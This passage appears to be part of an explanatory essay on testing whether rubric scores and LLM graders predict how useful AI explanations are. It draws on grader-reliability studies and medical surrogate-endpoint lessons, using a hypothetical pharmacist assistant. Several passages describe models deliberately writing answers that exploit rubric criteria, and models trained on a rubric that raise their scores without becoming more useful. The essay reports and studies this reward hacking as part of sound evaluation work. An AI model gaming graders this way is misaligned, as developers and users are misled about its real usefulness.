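At a threshold of 0.8, even a 75% chance of disease does not justify a biopsy, so the scan never changes the decision. Guo and colleagues reply that an evaluator can repeat the calculation for a range of utility functions. For yes-or-no states, the evaluator only needs to vary the probability at which the person should switch from one action to the other. If one explanation carries at least as much information as another at every threshold, it does so for every utility function.

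This works well for comparing explanations, but it often won't produce a winner, because one may be better at low thresholds and the other at high ones. The worst case across all thresholds is also too strict a test of whether a task is worth studying, since it is zero in the biopsy example. It is more practical to agree on a range of thresholds that doctors and patients consider reasonable and report the results across it. Using a quality score instead doesn't avoid the disagreement, since the weights in a rubric are also judgments about what matters.

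Experiments are also slow, and each one covers a single task. But the first two of the three values need no experiment with explanations. A developer can calculate the theoretic value from existing data and the human-complementary value from a pilot in which people work unaided, then drop unpromising tasks. The dependence on the task is harder to address. Explanations helped people spot fake reviews but not judge whether reviews were positive, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next. This is because the usefulness of explanations itself varies by task, which a general-purpose score hides.

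Another way to save time is to run one large experiment on how people respond to explanations, then use the results to improve new ones. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 21,263 judgments over four months from volunteers who decided whether a short text was written by a person or an AI, with hints such as "Look for em dashes." The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers trained a simulator to predict these judgments, then trained a language model to write hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

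In a new experiment with 693 people, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with these hints. It was 55.1% when a language model's simulated judgments replaced the volunteers' judgments in training, and 51.0% when the hints came from a model trained on an AI judge's preferences. For AI-written texts, that judge had usually preferred hints suggesting a human author.

The result is good evidence that data on human decisions make a better training target than an AI's preferences, but weaker evidence that the hints helped people understand the texts. A hint can give away the answer by its tone, and the training rewarded any hint that led to the right answer. The study had no group that worked without hints and none that saw only the AI's verdict. A language model standing in for a volunteer was right 76.4% of the time, so people might have done better by copying its answers. The simulator is also a proxy,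 so each round of training needs a new test with people.

A different objection is that some explanations are not meant to improve decisions. In a discussion of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman's blog post about the framework, one reader points out that a radiologist responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to rely on even a more accurate AI if it gives no reasons. Another argues that subjecting people to an unexplained decision fails to respect them. That reader imagines a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure, and grants the loan anyway. If the utility function counts only repayment, the explanation made the decision worse.

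Hullman replies that a full account should cover cases where the decision problem leaves out something that matters, as it does here. Adding fairness to the utility function would reverse the verdict on the loan officer. The framework also covers some uses of explanations to hold institutions to account, once the evaluator identifies the right decision. For a rejected applicant, the decision may be whether to appeal, and the unknown state is whether the bank made a mistake. A useful explanation would lead more wrongly rejected applicants to appeal, and fewer of the others.

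A duty to give an applicant reasons can hold even if the applicant will never act on them. People also want explanations to satisfy their curiosity or to feel better, as *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues, and may avoid ones that would distress them. For an explanation owed as a right, the more relevant tests are whether it is true and whether the person can understand it. Faithfulness matters in itself here, because a false reason breaches the duty even when it leads to a good decision.

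## Testing whether a rubric predicts usefulness

Once a developer has measured usefulness directly, they can also use the results to check whether a rubric's scores predict it. If the scores do, the developer can grade later explanations with the rubric and run fewer experiments. The eight tests below are roughly in order of increasing effort. The running example is a hypothetical AI assistant that tells pharmacists whether two drugs are safe to take together and explains why.

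### Fix the user, the task and the outcome

Before looking at any scores, the developer should write down who will read the explanations, what readers will do with them and how to measure the result. For the pharmacists, the measure could be the share of prescriptions they judge correctly in a set where the assistant is wrong about one in five.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, follows the principle from educational measurement that a score is valid for a particular use when evidence supports each step from the answer to the decision. A rubric could predict how well pharmacists decide without predicting what their patients understand.

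Fixing the outcome early also prevents a developer from later choosing the one that makes the rubric look best. A developer who compares eight marks with five outcomes gets 40 correlations, and on average two of them will be significant at the 5% level even if the rubric predicts none of the outcomes. Later results are hard to interpret without this step, though it produces no evidence about the rubric itself.

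### Check that the scores are reliable

A score that changes whenever someone repeats the grading can't predict anything well. If the errors in the score and in the outcome measure are random and unrelated, then:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_S\,\rho_U}$$

Here *ρ<sub>S</sub>* is the reliability of the score and *ρ<sub>U</sub>* is the reliability of the outcome measure. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the developer will observe a correlation of 0.3. Averaging several graders' scores increases reliability. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

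Raw agreement exaggerates reliability. Two graders who each pass 90% of explanations at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*, with the agreement expected by chance, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two random graders have a kappa of 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as graders in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. Chance alone doesn't explain this gap, because the paper's estimate of chance agreement, about a third, would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% excludes ties, but the kappa may include them.

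Their more important finding is that a grader can be both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. Its kappa was only 0.289 on a benchmark whose questions have objectively right answers. High repeatability was also easy to achieve because the researchers used a setting that makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer.

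Claude Opus 4.6, however, had almost no position bias and a kappa of 0.875 on the same benchmark. Norman and colleagues recommend running the grader at least three times, showing it each pair in both orders, reporting agreement corrected for chance, and using at least two benchmarks. These checks need no new human participants if the benchmarks already have labels.

### Why agreement between graders is not validity

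Graders can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose 20% of the variance in marks comes from how useful the explanations are, 60% from a shared liking for polished prose, and 20% from each grader's own errors. Two graders' marks then correlate at 0.8, but each grader's marks correlate with usefulness at only √0.2, or about 0.45. Averaging the marks of 100 such graders brings the reliability close to 1 but raises the correlation with usefulness only to about 0.50.

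Language models seem to share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. On criteria with an ordered scale, the two kinds of grader agreed more with each other than with human labels. Sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, because the two models were mostly wrong on the same cases.

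*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal analyses of human rights cases. Three language models agreed more on comprehensiveness (0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance) than three people did (0.09). Yet each model's marks correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The researchers conclude that the models followed a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the people's average was also a poor standard. At their level of agreement, an average of three people has a reliability of about 0.23, so even a perfect grader could expect a correlation with it of no more than 0.48.

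In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers. A majority vote among the graders didn't correct this, as one would expect when they all differ from the clinician in the same direction.

High agreement doesn't make a rubric hard to exploit either. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, compared six ways of producing general-purpose rubrics. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 answers that tried to score well while violating the criterion's intent. Another model graded them, and a third, which couldn't see the marks, decided which high-scoring answers really were violations. These are three of the six:

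| Source of the rubric | Agreement between graders (0 is chance) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 30% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI produced nearly the same agreement, but attacks succeeded much more often against Inverse CAI. The attack success rates are approximate because people confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the third model flagged.

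Some reliability statistics hardly describe the grader. KR-20, for example, measures how consistently results on a set of yes-or-no criteria vary together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that its value depends largely on which responses are in the sample. In the paper's example, a judge's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.52, the same value that a grader with no errors would have got.

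### Correlate the scores with the outcome on new cases

The next test uses explanations that nobody consulted when writing or adjusting the rubric. The developer grades them, measures how well pharmacists decide with each one, and calculates the correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of *r* at the 5% significance level, the number of explanations needed is approximately:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2 + 3$$

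The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The artanh function rescales correlations so that their uncertainty is about the same at every value. For *r* = 0.3, artanh(*r*) is 0.31, which gives 82 + 3 = 85 explanations. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194, and detecting one of 0.1 takes 783.

A sample large enough to detect a correlation can still be too small to measure it precisely. With 85 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.48.

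Each of the 85 explanations also needs several readers, because one pharmacist's decision is a very noisy measure of an explanation's usefulness. If a single decision has a reliability of 0.05, the average of 20 pharmacists' decisions has a reliability of about 0.51, so the study needs 85 × 20 = 1,700 decisions. Even then, noise in the outcome would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to about 0.21, and detecting that would take about 170 explanations.

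Factors other than explanation quality can also produce the correlation. Easy prescriptions tend to get both clear explanations and correct decisions, so clarity could predict accuracy even if clear writing helped nobody. Length could also mislead if graders reward long explanations and pharmacists decide more accurately just because they spend more time on them. And if the sample mixes a strong system with a weak one, much as the sales study pooled human consultants with an AI agent, the score may only reflect which system wrote each explanation.

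*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much difficulty and other differences between prompts can affect the correlation between a grader's scores and reference scores. A GPT-5 grader scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, and its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27.

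Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the grader's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that only about 0.06 of the 0.47 came from distinguishing between responses to the same prompt. The rest could still help identify topics on which a system does badly, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two explanations of the same case.

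The safest design therefore compares several explanations of the same prescription, all written by one system, and randomly assigns different pharmacists to each.

### Check what the score adds to simpler measures

A rubric may predict usefulness only because it tracks something a developer could easily measure, such as length, fluency or whether the assistant's answer is correct. Correctness matters most of these, because an explanation of a right answer will usually lead more readers to the right decision.

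Suppose the rubric score correlates at 0.4 with usefulness, correctness correlates at 0.6 with usefulness, and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other. The correlation between score and usefulness among answers that are equally correct is then:

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.5^2)(1-0.6^2)}} = 0.14$$

The rubric alone accounts for 16% of the variation in usefulness, but it adds only 1.3 percentage points to what correctness already explains. A developer would need about 376 explanations to detect a correlation of 0.14 that remains after accounting for correctness, so the usual sample of 85 can't rule out a small contribution, although it can reveal a large one.

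The same comparison is possible with labels that people have already assigned. If a rule based only on length and formatting reproduces 60% of the labels, a grader that agrees with 70% of them may have learned little about content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends reporting the best simple predictor's agreement with the labels alongside the grader's. It also found that seven model graders were very stable (0.945) but responded weakly when the quality they were supposed to judge changed (0.319).

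If long explanations help because they contain a needed warning, statistically adjusting for length also removes some of the rubric's real value. It is better to collect short and long explanations of the same case, with the same content as far as possible. It also helps to grade shuffled explanations, the control used for automated interpretability scores.

### Fit weights on one sample and test them on another

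A developer with outcome data may want to use it to improve the rubric's weights, but weights fitted to one sample will also fit chance patterns in it. If seven criteria are unrelated to usefulness and a developer fits their weights to 60 explanations, the fitted total will still have an average *R*² of about 7/59, or 0.12. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.34 with usefulness in those 60 explanations, although the expected correlation in new ones is zero.

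The weights therefore have to come from one sample and the reported correlation from another. The two samples shouldn't share prescriptions or pharmacists. If the first sample contains an explanation of a drug interaction and the second contains a reworded version, the weights can seem to work on new cases when they only reflect something specific to that interaction.

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure for essays, summaries and other texts. They turn a rubric into a fixed checklist and record a digital fingerprint of it so that any later change can be detected. They then use 200 human-scored texts to learn how checklist results correspond to human scores, and report agreement only on other texts.

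On one set of student essays graded by GPT-4o, this method raised chance-corrected agreement with human marks to 0.71, from 0.44 when the model was simply asked for a score. Part of the gain came from the 200 marked texts, which the rival methods didn't use in the main comparison, but further tests suggest that the checklist helped too. To predict usefulness, a developer would have to replace the human marks with measured outcomes.

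A good result on the second sample shows that the weights work for similar explanations, which come from a system that nobody has yet changed to raise its scores.

### Test whether raising the score raises the outcome

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same question. Trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, when the outcome that matters, such as strokes, would take years to appear. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers expect the surrogate to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome it replaces.

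The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly relying on a proxy can go wrong. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) noted that nobody knew whether using drugs to suppress frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack reduced the risk of sudden death. The treatment had seemed reasonable because people with these heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly.

The researchers selected patients whose premature beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, did so much harm that the researchers stopped using them early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). Premature beats were a surrogate that predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, yet the drugs more than doubled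 the death rate.

The *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* also mention a case similar to CAST, the ILLUMINATE trial, in which both deaths and levels of HDL, often called good cholesterol, increased.

In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) review why surrogates fail, and their reasons also apply to rubrics. A surrogate may accompany the outcome without causing it, as citations accompany careful writing. It may lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome, so improving it changes the outcome little. A treatment can also have effects that the surrogate doesn't capture. For example, a more confident tone might raise an explanation's clarity score but also lead pharmacists to accept more wrong advice.

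### Prentice's criterion and its limits

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should capture the whole effect of a treatment on the true outcome. Applied to a rubric, with *S* for the score, *U* for usefulness and *Z* for the version of the assistant, the criterion is:

$$P(U \mid S, Z) = P(U \mid S)$$

Explanations with the same score should be equally useful on average, whichever version wrote them. Suppose pharmacists decide correctly 70% of the time when they use explanations from the old version that score 80, but only 62% of the time when they use explanations from the new version with the same score. The rubric then fails this criterion, because something that affects pharmacists' decisions has changed without affecting the score.

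It is harder to show that a rubric passes the test than that it fails, because a small study may lack the statistical power to detect a difference between versions. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of power as one reason researchers moved from single trials to collections of trials.

Meeting the criterion doesn't prove causation either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that Prentice's approach doesn't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. In the pharmacy example, the difficulty of a prescription could be a common cause, since it affects both the score and the decision.

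With data from many trials, researchers can distinguish two kinds of association between a surrogate and an outcome. The association is patient-level if patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes, and trial-level if treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In CAST, premature heartbeats predicted death among patients, but suppressing them increased deaths.

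Trial-level association is what matters when researchers use a surrogate to judge a new treatment. In guidance that Weir and Taylor quote, NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, states that patient-level association alone is not sufficient. IQWiG, its German counterpart, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation is at least 0.85.

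Regulators often accept much weaker evidence. Between 1992 and 2019, 61% of the American cancer drug approvals based on surrogates relied on one with no documented correlation with survival. Surrogates also tend to make treatments look better. In a comparison of 185 trials, 62% of those that used surrogates found a positive effect, compared with 37% of those that measured final outcomes.

### Comparing versions of a system

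For an AI assistant, a randomised comparison between two versions plays the part of a clinical trial. The developer randomly assigns pharmacists to the current version or a new one, then records how much the average score and the pharmacists' accuracy change. Suppose six new versions give these results, each compared with the current one:

| New version | Gain in score (points) | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
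|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | −2 |

Among the first three versions, the gains in score and accuracy correlate perfectly, with accuracy rising one point for every two points of score. Version 6 lowers accuracy by two points, whereas extending the trend from those three versions would predict a gain of six. Across all six versions, the correlation is −0.66.

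A plot of the results shows a curve that rises and then falls, so the developer should release version 3 and stop pushing the score up. The correlation of −0.66 doesn't show that lower scores are better, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits. With only six versions, it is also very uncertain (95% interval −0.96 to 0.33).

The score could correlate at 0.4 with usefulness within every version, even if later versions are less useful. If version 6 pads every explanation, its better ones may still score higher than its worse ones. Like patient-level association, the correlation within versions wouldn't reveal that the change from version 3 to version 6 did harm.

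The example treats the accuracy gains as exact, but measuring real gains takes many decisions. If pharmacists are right 60% of the time with the current version, detecting a three-point gain takes about 4,100 independent decisions per version, and a one-point gain about 37,500. The German standard would be harder still to meet. Even if the observed correlation between score gains and accuracy gains were 0.95, it would take about 15 versions for the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to reach 0.85.

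Few developers could afford that, but they can test individual changes more cheaply. For example, a developer could take 100 explanations, add a citation to each, check that the score rises, and randomly assign pharmacists to the original or edited text. If the citations raise the score by five points and the pharmacists' accuracy stays the same, adding citations gains points without helping them. These tests are limited because a hand-made edit may not resemble the changes that training produces.

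### Repeat the test under selection or training

The developer has to test the score under the same optimization pressure as in use, because versions that engineers built for other reasons don't show what happens when an algorithm maximizes the score.

For best-of-*n* sampling, this means generating *n* explanations per prescription, then randomly showing pharmacists either the highest-scoring one or one picked by chance. If the developer has also measured the usefulness of every candidate, the recovery rate shows how much of the possible benefit the score captured:

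$$\text{recovery} = \frac{U_{\text{chosen by score}} - U_{\text{random}}}{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{random}}}$$

In Landesberg's study, choosing the response that the grader scored highest out of four recovered only 21.1% of the possible gain in the reference score. The grader picked the best response 31.6% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected by chance. One reason is that it used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were ties. When the same grader compared two responses directly, recovery rose to 61.2%, although some of those pairs were deliberately easy.

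Before training against a rubric, a developer can look for exploits by having a model attack each criterion. Roy and colleagues did this and used the results to rewrite their rubric. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between graders hardly changed. But the rewritten rubric was no better at predicting which ordinary answers people prefer (64.9% correct, compared with 65.0% before).

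During training, a developer needs measures that the training doesn't optimize. With a rubric of 12 criteria, for example, the developer might train on eight and hold out four. If scores rise on the eight but not on the four, the model has learned to satisfy the criteria it was trained on without improving more generally.

A rise on all 12 is encouraging but doesn't prove that the explanations have become more useful, because the whole rubric may lack something, such as a penalty for false statements. The exploitation rate can't reveal such a gap either. The developer therefore also needs to save the model at intervals during training and measure how well pharmacists make decisions using each saved version.

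Once the developer uses those measurements to choose a version, they tend to overstate how useful that version is. Suppose 20 saved versions are equally good, and the developer tests each with 1,500 decisions. Random error alone will make the best-scoring version seem about 2.4 percentage points more useful than it is. The chosen version therefore needs a final test with pharmacists and prescriptions that weren't used to choose it.

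### Repeat the test when something changes

A result applies only to the combination of system, grader, rubric and users that was tested. Roy and colleagues treat a grader with two different rubrics as two different measuring instruments, so even a small change of wording calls for at least a new reliability check. A company can also update the model behind a grader without telling anyone. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and warn that their figures are a snapshot because of such updates.

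Nagl recommends using the same version of the grading model throughout. Nagl also describes mixing in scripts with known scores, a precaution from high-stakes exams that works for models too. If the marks for those scripts drift, the grader has changed. This takes very little effort, but it can't detect a change in the explanations or in the people who read them.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a way to check whether scores still predict outcomes in a new setting. The developer first learns from one system's explanations what outcome each score predicts. For every new system, period or group of users, the developer then measures a small sample of outcomes and tests whether the predictions are right on average.

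Suppose the average score predicts that pharmacists will be right 70% of the time with a new version, but they are right only 62% of the time. If the prediction is precise, about 270 independent decisions give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The developer can then recalibrate the scores with new outcome data or stop using them for that version.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on five systems, one of which they had deliberately made unhelpful. The scores overestimated that system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the check detected this without raising a false alarm for the other four. But a gap of 0.31 is easy to find, and the study used ratings from GPT-5, a more expensive model, as the outcome, so it doesn't show how well the method works with human decisions. The check also compares only averages, so a version could pass even if it helped experienced pharmacists more than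 predicted and trainees less.

In this study, an expensive rating cost 16 times as much as a cheap grade. By collecting expensive ratings for 5% of responses, the researchers ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the full cost. That fraction is consistent with collecting expensive ratings for only one of the five systems. If a cheap grade costs 1 unit, five cheap grades and 5% of an expensive rating cost 5.8 units per prompt, compared with 80 units for five expensive ratings. Collecting expensive ratings for 5% of every system's responses, to check each system, would cost 9 units per prompt and still save almost 90%.

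People can also generalize too far from negative results. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the result of CAST to patients with heart conditions that the trial never studied. Similarly, a rubric that fails to predict usefulness for pharmacists might still predict it for patients, and only a test with patients would show whether it does.

### Choosing tests to fit the use

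How much of this is worth doing depends on what the score will decide. These estimates use the earlier figures and assume that each decision takes a pharmacist two minutes:

| Use of the score | Tests with people | Decisions | Pharmacists' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes dashboard | Correlation on new cases, with 85 explanations and 20 readers each | 1,700 | 57 hours |
| Release decision | Randomised comparison of the old and new versions | 3,000 per release | 100 hours |
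| Training reward | Outcomes at six points in training, then a final comparison on fresh cases | 12,000 per run | 400 hours |

A dashboard that only alerts staff to possible problems needs a fixed outcome, a reliable grader and evidence that the scores correlate with the outcome. The same 1,700 decisions give a rough estimate of whether the rubric predicts the outcome better than length and correctness alone. After that, known scripts can run continuously, and a check of about 270 decisions after each major change takes nine hours. If the developer can't collect the first 1,700 decisions, they should label the dashboard as a measure of compliance with the rubric, since nobody will know whether it measures usefulness.

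A release decision should depend more on the randomised comparison than on the score. With 1,500 decisions per version, the comparison can detect a change in accuracy of about five percentage points. The rubric is still useful for choosing which of many candidate versions to compare, and for finding out why a version did badly. If someone records both the score gain and the accuracy gain each time, then after several releases the developer will also have some initial trial-level evidence without running extra experiments.

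A rubric used as a training reward needs all eight tests, because training is the most thorough search for its weaknesses. The 12,000 decisions don't include the edits that test single criteria, and 400 hours of specialists' time may cost more than training a small model. Online workers would be cheaper, but the results would describe them rather than specialists. A developer who can't pay for the tests could instead use the rubric to choose among a few explanations, and run one randomised comparison to check whether the chosen ones help more than randomly chosen ones.
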